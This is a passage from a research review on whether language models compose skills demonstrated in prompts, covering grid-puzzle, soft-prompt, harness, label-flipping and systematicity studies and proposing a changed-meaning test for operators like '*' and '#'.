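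### Grid puzzles with and without single-step examples

*COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison on stronger models. It generates puzzles about coloured objects on a grid that test composition by steps. The model has to produce the grid that results from one or more transformations, such as moving each object up by one cell and then rotating it by 90 degrees. A code lists the transformations in order, either by name (`translate_up`, `rotate90`) or with arbitrary labels (`t1`, `t2`), which resemble the operators `*` and `#`.

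In an appendix, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues tested five models released in 2025 on prompts with five examples each. Some prompts mixed single and composed transformations, and others contained only composed ones. The query required either a combination shown in the examples or a new one. The table shows how many of about 50 grids each model reproduced perfectly, first with named transformations and then with arbitrary labels.

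| Model | Shown combination, mixed examples | Shown combination, composed only | New combination, mixed examples | New combination, composed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39, 28 | 35, 27 | 14, 18 | 11, 4 |
| o3 | 19, 13 | 18, 20 | 4, 8 | 0, 1 |
| DeepSeek R1T2 | 8, 5 | 10, 11 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 7, 1 | 11, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1, 1 | 5, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

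On new combinations, single-step examples seem to have helped the two models that solved any puzzles. The largest gain was from 4 to 18, by Gemini 3 Pro with arbitrary labels. A model should gain most with arbitrary labels if it uses the examples to learn what each label means, since a name like `rotate90` already describes the operation.

The apparent conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding should be checked against the columns for shown combinations, because their composite examples always showed the same combination as the query. The results in those columns are mixed. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better with single-step examples in the prompt (67 puzzles against 62 over both kinds of code), while the other four models all did worse (55 against 82 in total). Those losses may not be due to interference. Every prompt had five examples, so each single-step example replaced a composed one and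 left the models with fewer demonstrations of the composed task.

The samples are also small. The 50 prompts in each setting came from five sets of transformations, and each model answered each prompt once, so one or two easy sets could account for much of a difference in scores. Difficulty clearly depended on more than the number of steps. With named transformations, Gemini 3 Pro solved 24 puzzles that required deeper combinations than any in the examples, but only 14 that required new combinations of the same depth as the examples.

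Single-step examples can therefore help a capable model with a combination it hasn't seen. It remains unclear whether they help or hurt these models when the prompt already shows the right combination. Testing that would require adding single-step examples while keeping the composed ones fixed.

### Finding a fruit on a hidden map

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a task in which the prompt describes a map only indirectly. In one version, 16 fruits occupy the cells of a four-by-four grid. The prompt lists the fruits along a random walk of 48 to 80 cells, so consecutive fruits in the list are adjacent on the grid. Six pairs of fruits then demonstrate the task, which is to name the fruit two cells to the right. The prompt never states this rule or shows the grid.

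Each demonstration, or "shot", in this study is a complete solved problem with its own walk, pairs and answer. The fruits are in different places each time, so a model can't copy answers from one problem to the next. With 32 demonstrations, GPT-6.1-Terra answered more than 80% of the queries correctly. Matsutani and colleagues had turned off its reasoning and limited replies to 16 tokens, so it could not write out a route.

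There is a shortcut, however. On the four-by-four grid, no fruit appears in more than one pair. The six pairs and the query rule out 13 of the 16 fruits, so a model that merely avoids fruits it has already seen in the pairs can guess among three. If it always did this and guessed at random, its accuracy would be

$$P(\text{answer is among the three}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{among the three}) = 1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 33\%$$

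Matsutani and colleagues found that this kind of elimination accounts for a large part of the improvement. But demonstrations also made models, especially the closed ones, better at choosing among the remaining three. They also shuffled the walk in the query, which destroys the information about neighbouring cells. The Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, did almost as well as before. The closed models, including GPT-6.1-Terra, did clearly worse, so they were evidently using the map to some extent.

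Moving two cells to the right is a composite task in that it repeats a one-cell move. The walk supplies one-cell moves, though in every direction and without labels, and the pairs show the two-cell result. A model that combines them does something close to what a mixed prompt requires. But each added demonstration shows the whole task, so the gains correspond to those from composite examples, which also helped the older models. The condition closest to adding parts used demonstrations with walks but no pairs, and the Qwen3 models did much worse in it than with complete demonstrations.

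The study also looked for the map inside the Qwen3 models. A probe identified neighbouring fruits about equally well with and without demonstrations, so the demonstrations did not seem to improve the map itself. Matsutani and colleagues argue that the demonstrations made the models use the map more. As evidence, they compared the damage from erasing the map with the damage from erasing a random part of the internal state. Sixteen demonstrations increased the difference in all 15 combinations of model and grid, significantly in 12. But erasing the map became more harmful in only eight of the 15. In the other seven, the difference grew because random erasure became less harmful, which is weaker evidence that the models used the map more.

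### Skills as learned vectors

A prompt can also supply a skill without any examples. A soft prompt is a short series of trained vectors that go into the model in place of the embeddings of real words. The model's own weights stay fixed. *When Skills Fail to Compose* used a separate soft prompt of 20 vectors for each skill and tested whether two separately learned skills work together when both soft prompts come before the same input.

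Six of the skills transformed strings of digits. For example, one moved the first digit to the end, turning `26647378` into `66473782`, and another swapped neighbouring digits, turning that result into `66747328`. Six others edited the name or the total in a short record. The experimenters always supplied the right skills in the right order, so the model didn't have to recognise the composite task or work out its steps.

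If success at one skill is independent of success at the other, a model that applies each of two skills with 95% accuracy should apply both correctly about 90% of the time. The measured accuracies were far lower when the model had to apply both skills in one call (a single run from input to answer). In the two-call condition, the model applied the first skill and wrote down the result in one call, then applied the other skill to that result in a second call.

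| Task and model | One call (%) | Two calls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6.4 | 100.0 |
| Digits, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.3 | 99.9 |
| Digits, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9 | 88.2 |
| Digits, Gemma 3 1B | 2.7 | 100.0 |
| Records, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7.6 | 100.0 |
| Records, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.1 | 100.0 |
| Records, Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0 | 99.0 |

The 88.2% is low mainly because one of the 7B model's skills failed to train properly. Excluding that training run, the figure is 98.1%.

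Two calls give the model more computation, taking 1.6 to 2.1 times as long on the digit tasks, and supply the intermediate result as text, so the second call is an ordinary simple task. The gap between the columns therefore reflects both the difficulty of composing internally and the benefit of writing down the first result, much as chain-of-thought does.

The digit models could compose some operations in one call. They had practised several operations before the experiment, and each new skill was trained alongside most of them. When a new skill was paired with one of these familiar operations, median accuracy was 100% in both orders. The failures occurred on pairs of new skills, which had never appeared together in training.

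Training skills alongside other learned skills made them work better in combination, but mostly with the exact vectors used in training. In two Qwen models, this training raised median accuracy on the combinations to 98.0% and 95.3%. Accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5% when the experimenters replaced the partner skill with a different set of vectors for the same operation, even though the new vectors worked at least 90% of the time alone. The skills had apparently adapted to particular vectors and not to the operation those vectors performed.

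Some of the problems are specific to soft prompts. An artificial gap of 20 positions between a digit skill and its input was enough to make 63 of 66 skills almost useless. Training with random or neutral material between the skill and its input made the skills more robust to such gaps. On the smallest model, though, a second learned skill still suppressed the first in 73 of 81 cases.

The errors also differed from those expected from task matching. In the digit tasks, most wrong answers matched neither skill alone. Record editing came closer to task matching, since the first edit appeared in 60 to 72% of outputs and the second in only 10 to 30%. The soft-prompt results therefore do little to explain why examples of `*` interfere with a `* #` query.

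### Skills as documents with worked examples

The same study includes a version much closer to few-shot prompting, in which a short document replaced each record-editing skill. Each document contained a name, a description, a procedure and two worked examples. The prompt included the documents for both edits and stated their order.

Each record had a name, a city and a total. Three skills changed the name, such as by putting the surname first, and three changed the total, by adding 5, doubling it or rounding it down to a multiple of 10. The six skills form 30 ordered pairs. The table shows how the 7B model did with the documents. A pair "matches" if the accuracy of one call was within ten percentage points of the accuracy of two, and "interferes" if one call was at least ten points worse and the difference was statistically significant. A few pairs were neither, and one was not eligible for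 the comparison.

| Edits | Pairs | Matching | Interfering | Average advantage of two calls, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To different fields | 18 | 16 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Both to the name | 6 | 1 | 3 | 9.6 |
| Both to the total | 6 | 0 | 6 | 62.7 |

With soft prompts, all 30 pairs interfered. Documents raised one-call accuracy across all pairs from 2.0% to 70.2%. Only one pair of name edits had the same accuracy with one call as with two, and the model got that pair wrong every time either way.

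Edits to different fields are composition by parts, which older models also handled best. When both edits change the total, the second must be applied to the result of the first, and the order matters. A total of 40 becomes 85 if the model doubles it and then adds 5, but 90 if it adds 5 first. All six pairs of edits to the total interfered, even though the prompt gave the order.

The model may fail on these six pairs because the order of the edits matters, or because they are the only pairs that require two arithmetic operations on the same number, which a 7B model may find hard without writing down the first result. The edits to names also share a field but give the same result in either order, and their average gap was much smaller. Testing order-dependent edits that involve no arithmetic would help separate the two explanations. The researchers also chose to divide the pairs by field after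 seeing the 7B results, so the division needs a new test. Documents helped the smaller models less. Interference remained in all four pairs that qualified for the comparison at 0.5B and in nine of twelve at 1.5B.

Another condition kept only the worked examples and the names of the skills, so the prompt was almost a few-shot prompt with examples of simple tasks but not composite ones. On edits to different fields, the 7B model scored 82.4% in one call with this prompt, compared with 91.7% with the full documents and 49.1% with the procedures but no examples. Examples of single edits can therefore help a lot with a composite query, at least when the prompt names the skills and the edits don't affect each other. For two edits to the total, one call with the examples scored 86 points lower than two calls with the full documents.

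When the prompt included all six documents instead of only the two needed, one-call accuracy on edits to different fields fell from around 90% to between 41% and 62%, depending on the wording of the documents and examples. Accuracy on single edits also fell, from 98% to 85%, which again suggests interference that isn't specific to composition. But the drops could also come from the much longer prompt, since the study didn't test unrelated text of the same length in place of the four extra documents.

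Like expanded chain-of-thought, these prompts identify the skills and their order, but they don't have the model write the intermediate result. The six failures with totals suggest that, for some tasks, telling a model which skill each step uses is not enough unless it can also write down each step's result.

### Practising skills in training

A model can also gain skills through further training of its weights. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared two ways of doing this in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some models trained on single operations, such as one change to a list of numbers, and others on sequences of operations, in which they had to carry each result forward to the next step.

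Training on single operations often improved those operations but did not reliably help with sequences. Training on sequences substantially improved performance on sequences and mostly preserved or improved performance on single operations. The first result parallels the finding that composite examples in a prompt help more than simple ones. The second differs from the prompting results, where composite examples made answers to simple queries worse. Training can adjust the weights until a model performs both kinds of task, whereas a prompted model has to choose between them as it answers.

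### Splitting the task outside the model

If models do well when each call contains only one step, a program could split the task into steps. A harness is the software around a language model that decides what text each call receives and what happens to the output. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied a harness called a Recursive Language Model. It keeps a long input outside the model's context, and the model writes code that passes small pieces of the input to further calls and combines their answers.

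Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on short tasks, with and without harnesses, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Without a harness, the model often learned the short tasks well but improved less on the long ones. With the recursive harness, performance on the long tasks closely followed performance on the short ones. After training with this harness on questions about one set of texts, the model could also answer similar questions about spam messages by dividing the work in the same way.

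The researchers' explanation is that a long or unfamiliar task can consist entirely of familiar calls. For example, a call that labels one short message looks the same whether the full input has a hundred messages or ten thousand. For one type of task, the researchers could check the answers to individual calls, and these were about as accurate in the new tasks as in the training tasks.

Access to smaller calls was not enough by itself. Another harness, Pi, could hand work to further calls, but the model often learned strategies that worked only on short inputs, such as reading a fixed part of the data or writing out long lists by hand. A harness that let the model write code but not make further calls did well when a program could solve the task, but did poorly when the model had to judge each piece itself.

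None of these experiments mixed simple-task and composite examples, so they don't show that a harness removes the failure that Liu and colleagues found. A harness could plausibly avoid it, though. For `* Rich Humble #`, a program could send the pair of words to one call with only the `*` examples, then send `Poor Proud` to another with only the `#` examples. Neither call would contain a composite query or any examples of the wrong task. But to write that program, the model would first have to identify the two operators in the query and sort the examples by operator. The harness would carry the intermediate result from one step to the next, while the model would still have to handle step alignment.

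## What does following a prompt show about understanding it?

A model can answer `* Rich Humble #` with `Proud Poor` without combining the two skills that the prompt demonstrates. It might have learned both operations from the simple-task examples and applied them in turn, or it might have ignored those examples and learned the whole mapping from the composite ones as a single operation. When a task resembles ordinary text, a model might learn nothing from the examples and just recognise a familiar pattern.

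All three processes can produce the same answers, so accuracy can't tell them apart. If a model uses process $i$ for a share $s_i$ of the queries and gets a share $a_i$ of those right, then

$$\text{Acc} = \sum_i s_i\, a_i$$

With three processes, a single accuracy score gives one measurement for five unknowns. Changes in accuracy are more informative. For example, accuracy rises when simple-task examples are added under expanded chain-of-thought, though the model may partly be learning the format. Inspecting the model's internals doesn't always help, because some correct answers come with no detectable intermediate value.

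A prompt is more informative if each process gives a different answer to it. Two earlier debates, one about instructions and one about labels, show why.

### Instructions that ask for the wrong task

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested how well models could identify whether one sentence followed from another. Some prompts described this task. Others contained a question about something else, such as grammar, or an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes.

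In the few-shot tests, models did about as well with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. T0++, a model trained to follow instructions, scored 78% without examples when the prompt asked whether the first sentence was grammatical, the same as with one of the proper instructions. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered yes every time and scored only 52.7%. Because of such results, Webson and Pavlick seriously doubted that models understand instructions as people do. However, most of their few-shot results come from models whose weights they trained on the examples, and only the GPT-3 results involve in-context learning.

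The argument also assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. But Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* that people ignore such instructions too. With one irrelevant remark, people scored 79% and four models scored between 67% and 83%.

People and most of the models did respond differently to misleading instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues tested these instructions on sentence pairs for which the stated task and the usual task had opposite answers, so each answer showed which task the person or model had performed. People mostly did what the instruction asked. T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do the usual task instead, judging whether the second sentence followed from the first. GPT-4 behaved more like people, though its results varied a lot between instructions.

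### Random and flipped labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six models 16 labelled examples of tasks such as judging sentiment, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores more, typically by 3 to 16 points. They concluded that the examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

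Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied with a counter-example from slightly different but equally valid settings, and proposed new measures of how much correct labels matter. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels instead of randomising them, so positive reviews were labelled "negative". Small models ignored the flipped labels and relied on what they already knew, while large models could follow them. Large models could also learn labels like "foo" and "bar". Training models to follow instructions strengthened both their ability to learn labels from the prompt and their reliance on the labels' usual meanings, but it strengthened the reliance more. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) likewise found that flipped labels usually lowered performance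 significantly in models that could do the task.

Flipping the labels in a prompt is a better test of whether a model uses them than randomizing them. Random labels follow no rule, so even a model that normally learns from labels may rely on its training instead. A score that barely changes with random labels therefore doesn't show that the model ignores labels in general. Flipped labels follow a different rule that leads to a different answer, so a model that gives this answer must have used the labels.

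### Changing what an operator means

The same logic suggests a test for mixed prompts. Suppose that the simple-task examples show `*` turning words into capitals (`* Dry Lie` → `DRY LIE`), while the swap examples, the composite examples and the query `* Rich Humble #` stay the same. The process behind the answer should then be visible:

| What the model does | Answer with the original examples | Answer after the change |
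|---|---|---|
| Combines the skills from the simple-task examples | `Proud Poor` | `HUMBLE RICH` |
| Learns the whole mapping from the composite examples | `Proud Poor` | `Proud Poor` |
| Performs only the task marked by `*` | `Poor Proud` | `RICH HUMBLE` |
| Performs only the task marked by `#` | `Humble Rich` | `Humble Rich` |

Ordinary accuracy can't separate the processes in the first two rows, but after the change they give different answers. A suitable measure of whether a model combines the skills is

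$$\text{effect} = P(\texttt{HUMBLE RICH} \mid \text{changed}) - P(\texttt{HUMBLE RICH} \mid \text{original})$$

The subtraction removes any tendency to write this answer regardless of what `*` means.

No known study has run this test. Liu and colleagues came closest, but they made the reverse change, altering the composite examples to show capitals and leaving the simple-task examples alone. They reported only accuracy.

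A large effect would be strong evidence that the model combined the skills, but a small one would be hard to interpret because the changed prompt contradicts itself. The composite examples still use `*` in a task with opposites, and a sensible reader might trust them over the simple-task examples because they look more like the query.

Models can be very sensitive to such conflicts. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5 14B to read one word as if it were another. If "letter" means "mouse", then "The cat chased the tiny gray" should continue with "letter". The instruction raised the probability of the substitute from 0 to 59%, averaged over 870 ordered pairs of words. But adding a single sentence that used "mouse" in its ordinary sense made the model prefer "mouse" again. Without the instruction, such sentences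 had little effect. Composite examples that keep the old meaning of `*` could similarly override a new one.

The contradiction disappears if the composite examples never use `*`. They could instead use a third operator, `~`, for capitals, so that `~ Eager Proud #` becomes `PROUD EAGER`. Only the simple-task examples would then show what `*` means. A model that combines the skills should answer `* Rich Humble #` with `Proud Poor` if `*` means opposites, and with `humble rich` if it means lower case. A model that copies the composite task would answer `HUMBLE RICH` in both cases. This version is harder because the model has to apply the structure of one combination to another, but a correct change in its answers would leave little doubt that it had used the simple-task examples.

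Prompts can give a symbol a new meaning. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), examples such as `4+3=8` and `3+2=6` taught models to add two numbers and then add 1. But every example combined both steps, so a model could learn the whole mapping at once. *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them* (2025) redefined the arithmetic operators by training models on bare expressions, then tested them on word problems. This tests whether a new meaning carries over to another format, but the models learned that meaning in training, not from the prompt.

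### Nonsense words for directions

A model can also fail to combine new symbols because it never learned them. McPheat, Kaur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DecompSR* with short stories about where things are on a grid. Each sentence relates two neighbours, such as "A is to the left of B", and the question asks for the direction between two things in the story. The number of steps is the number of sentences the model has to chain together.

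One version replaced the direction words with invented ones. The prompt introduced these by pairing five nonsense stories with equivalent English ones, without translating any word individually. The table shows accuracy as a fraction from 0 to 1.

| Steps | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, nonsense | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
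| 5 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

McPheat and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls to the level of guessing at two or more steps, and that this shows the models cannot understand and compose systematically. That description fits GPT-4o, but o4-mini scored at least twice the 0.125 expected from guessing uniformly among eight directions.

The largest drop for both models also occurs at one step, where there is nothing to compose. At every depth, o4-mini kept 46 to 52% of its English accuracy. If it had a separate chance of misreading the new word at each step, that fraction should shrink as the number of steps grows. Perhaps it worked out either most of the vocabulary for a given problem or very little of it. These results are better evidence about how hard the words are to learn than about how hard they are to combine. Nonsense names for the things in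 the stories made little difference, so unfamiliar words were not a problem in themselves.

For prompts with `*` and `#`, it is therefore important to test each operator alone, as Xu and colleagues did.

### Changing a number in a description

In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) changed part of a prompt to test whether models used it, though their task requires estimation rather than composition. They showed models a few numbers scattered around a hidden average and asked for the next one. Some prompts also described the average, for instance as probably close to 510, and stated how precise this description was.

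An ideal predictor weighs the description against the examples. If $m$ is the average according to the description, $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the $n$ example numbers, and the description is as precise as $c$ examples, the best guess is

$$\frac{c\,m + n\,\bar{y}}{c+n}$$

With $m = 510$ and four examples that average 550, the best guess is 514 if $c = 36$ but 530 if $c = 4$.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how many extra examples a description was worth to each model. A description with $c = 36$ was worth 34.6 extra examples to the ideal predictor, but less than a third of that to each of the five models tested without reasoning. With reasoning, four of six models made errors almost as small as the ideal predictor's.

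They then kept the same accurate descriptions but stated their precision as $c = 4$. The ideal figure fell to 13.7, and the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and Gemma 4 31B, all with reasoning, fell to between 11 and 14. Only the stated precision had changed, so the models must have used it. This is much better evidence than a low error alone, which the models could have achieved by trusting every description. The changed-meaning test would provide the same kind of evidence about `*`.

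### Systematicity

The philosophical debate about such tests goes back to 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that people who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity and explained it by supposing that the mind builds thoughts out of reusable parts. They argued that a neural network could just as well learn one sentence without the other. If a network was systematic, they argued, that was either an accident of its training or because it implemented a system of symbols.

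On this view, a model that can handle `* Dry Lie` and `Sad Less #` but not `* Rich Humble #` lacks something basic. But a correct answer to the third prompt would not settle whether the model has it, because Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why the abilities always occur together.

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni showed that a standard transformer can learn to be systematic. They trained it on 100,000 small invented languages. In one, "dax" might mean a green circle, "dax fep" three green circles, and "zup" a red circle, so "zup fep" must mean three red circles. The meanings changed from one language to the next, so the network had to infer them from the examples. It then interpreted new instructions about as systematically as people did. This refutes the claim that such networks can't be systematic, but it only partly answers Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the ability came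 from special training rather than the architecture.

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same training to puzzles about objects on a grid. An object's shape, its colour and the presence of a certain neighbour each trigger a transformation, such as a rotation or a shift by one cell. The transformation that each cue triggers changes with every puzzle. The test requires all three transformations at once. The prompt contained either three examples of the full combination, or six examples of single transformations and six of pairs. The table gives the percentage of grids that each model got exactly right.

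| Model | Full combination shown | Only single transformations and pairs shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1 | 2.7 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 64.0 | 0.5 |
| 8B model trained on similar puzzles | 95.7 | 0.7 |
| Small transformer trained on changing meanings | 99.9 | 78.3 |

GPT-4o's failure on the harder condition is weak evidence, because the model also failed most puzzles when the prompt included the full combination. The o3-mini result is stronger evidence, because over 30% of that model's errors consisted of applying just one of the three transformations, which resembles task matching in mixed prompts.

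Examples of single transformations seem to have helped the small transformer. Without them, its average accuracy over four versions of the dataset fell from 86.7% to 75.3%. The results varied by 6 to 13 points between versions, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the effect is the opposite of the one Liu and colleagues found in language models. Training in which the meanings keep changing may teach a network to use simple-task examples that would distract an ordinary language model.

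Even these puzzles may not test everything systematicity requires. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) object in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* that many tests use operations that are named in the input and hardly interact. This is true of opposites and swap, where the operators name the two steps and the order doesn't affect the answer. In their own test, a network sees two boards of digits and must find a series of moves that turns one into the other. Several moves can affect the same cells, so a later move may hide or undo an earlier one.

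Qi and colleagues trained seven small transformers from scratch. The largest solved 79.6% of ordinary new problems, 55.3% of the problems designed to test these interactions, and 15.8% of the hardest third. The 55.3% rose to 78.4% when they confined the moves to separate parts of the board in all but the longest problems, but to only 65.3% when they supplied every move except the last. They describe both changes as restoring performance to roughly the ordinary level, but the second did so only when the network could make eight attempts.

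If this critique is right, a correct answer to `* Rich Humble #` shows at most that a model can carry out a combination that the query spells out. None of the tests with operators measure the separate ability to work out which skills a problem requires.

### Competence and performance

Interpreting failures takes as much care as interpreting successes. Linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. He argued that a machine may have an ability but fail a test of it because of the test's demands, and that a fair comparison has to allow for the different constraints on people and machines.

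In one task from *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), the prompt defines new arithmetic operators and a rule for combining them. In its written reasoning, o3-mini explained the rule correctly but then left out the last of three operations. Its explanation suggests that it understood the rule but made a mistake in applying it. Scoring only the final answer would not distinguish this mistake from a failure to understand the prompt.

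The format of a test can also hide an ability. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) used puzzles about number words, in which operations are usually implicit, as in "twenty three" for 20 + 3. Making the operators explicit helped models reliably only when the symbols were familiar, like `+`. In the *DecompSR* tests, o4-mini scored 0.30 on one-step problems in Swedish, well below its 0.51 with nonsense words. The nonsense words were new to the model, so the lower Swedish score probably came from something about the test other than unfamiliar words for "left" and "right".

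Reasoning can reveal competence too. The two runs of Claude Opus 4.6 in the study by Nguyen and colleagues differed only in whether reasoning was on, and the model made far less use of a precise description without it. Further training is different, because it may create an ability instead of revealing one. The 8B model in the grid puzzles went from 0.7% to 78.2% after extra training on the examples in the test puzzles. This shows that the network could learn to combine the transformations, but not that it could already do so.

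The inferences from success and from failure follow the same rule. If $R$ is a test result and $S$ is the hypothesis that a model uses the compositional structure of its prompt, then

$$\frac{P(S \mid R)}{P(\text{not } S \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid S)}{P(R \mid \text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)}$$

A result supports one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. Suppose a model that combines skills would answer `Proud Poor` 90% of the time, and a model that has learned the whole mapping from composite examples would do so 80% of the time. Seeing that answer multiplies the odds that the model combines skills by only about 1.1. If the meaning of `*` were changed, and the first model would then answer `HUMBLE RICH` 60% of the time and the second 1% of the time, seeing that answer would multiply the odds by 60.

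Suppose a model that has the ability would still fail half the time in an awkward format, and a model without it would always fail. A single failure then only halves the odds that the model has the ability. Repeating the same kind of prompt adds little, because the same obstacle may cause every failure. Failures across different formats would be stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability, provided that it can perform each simple task alone in those formats.
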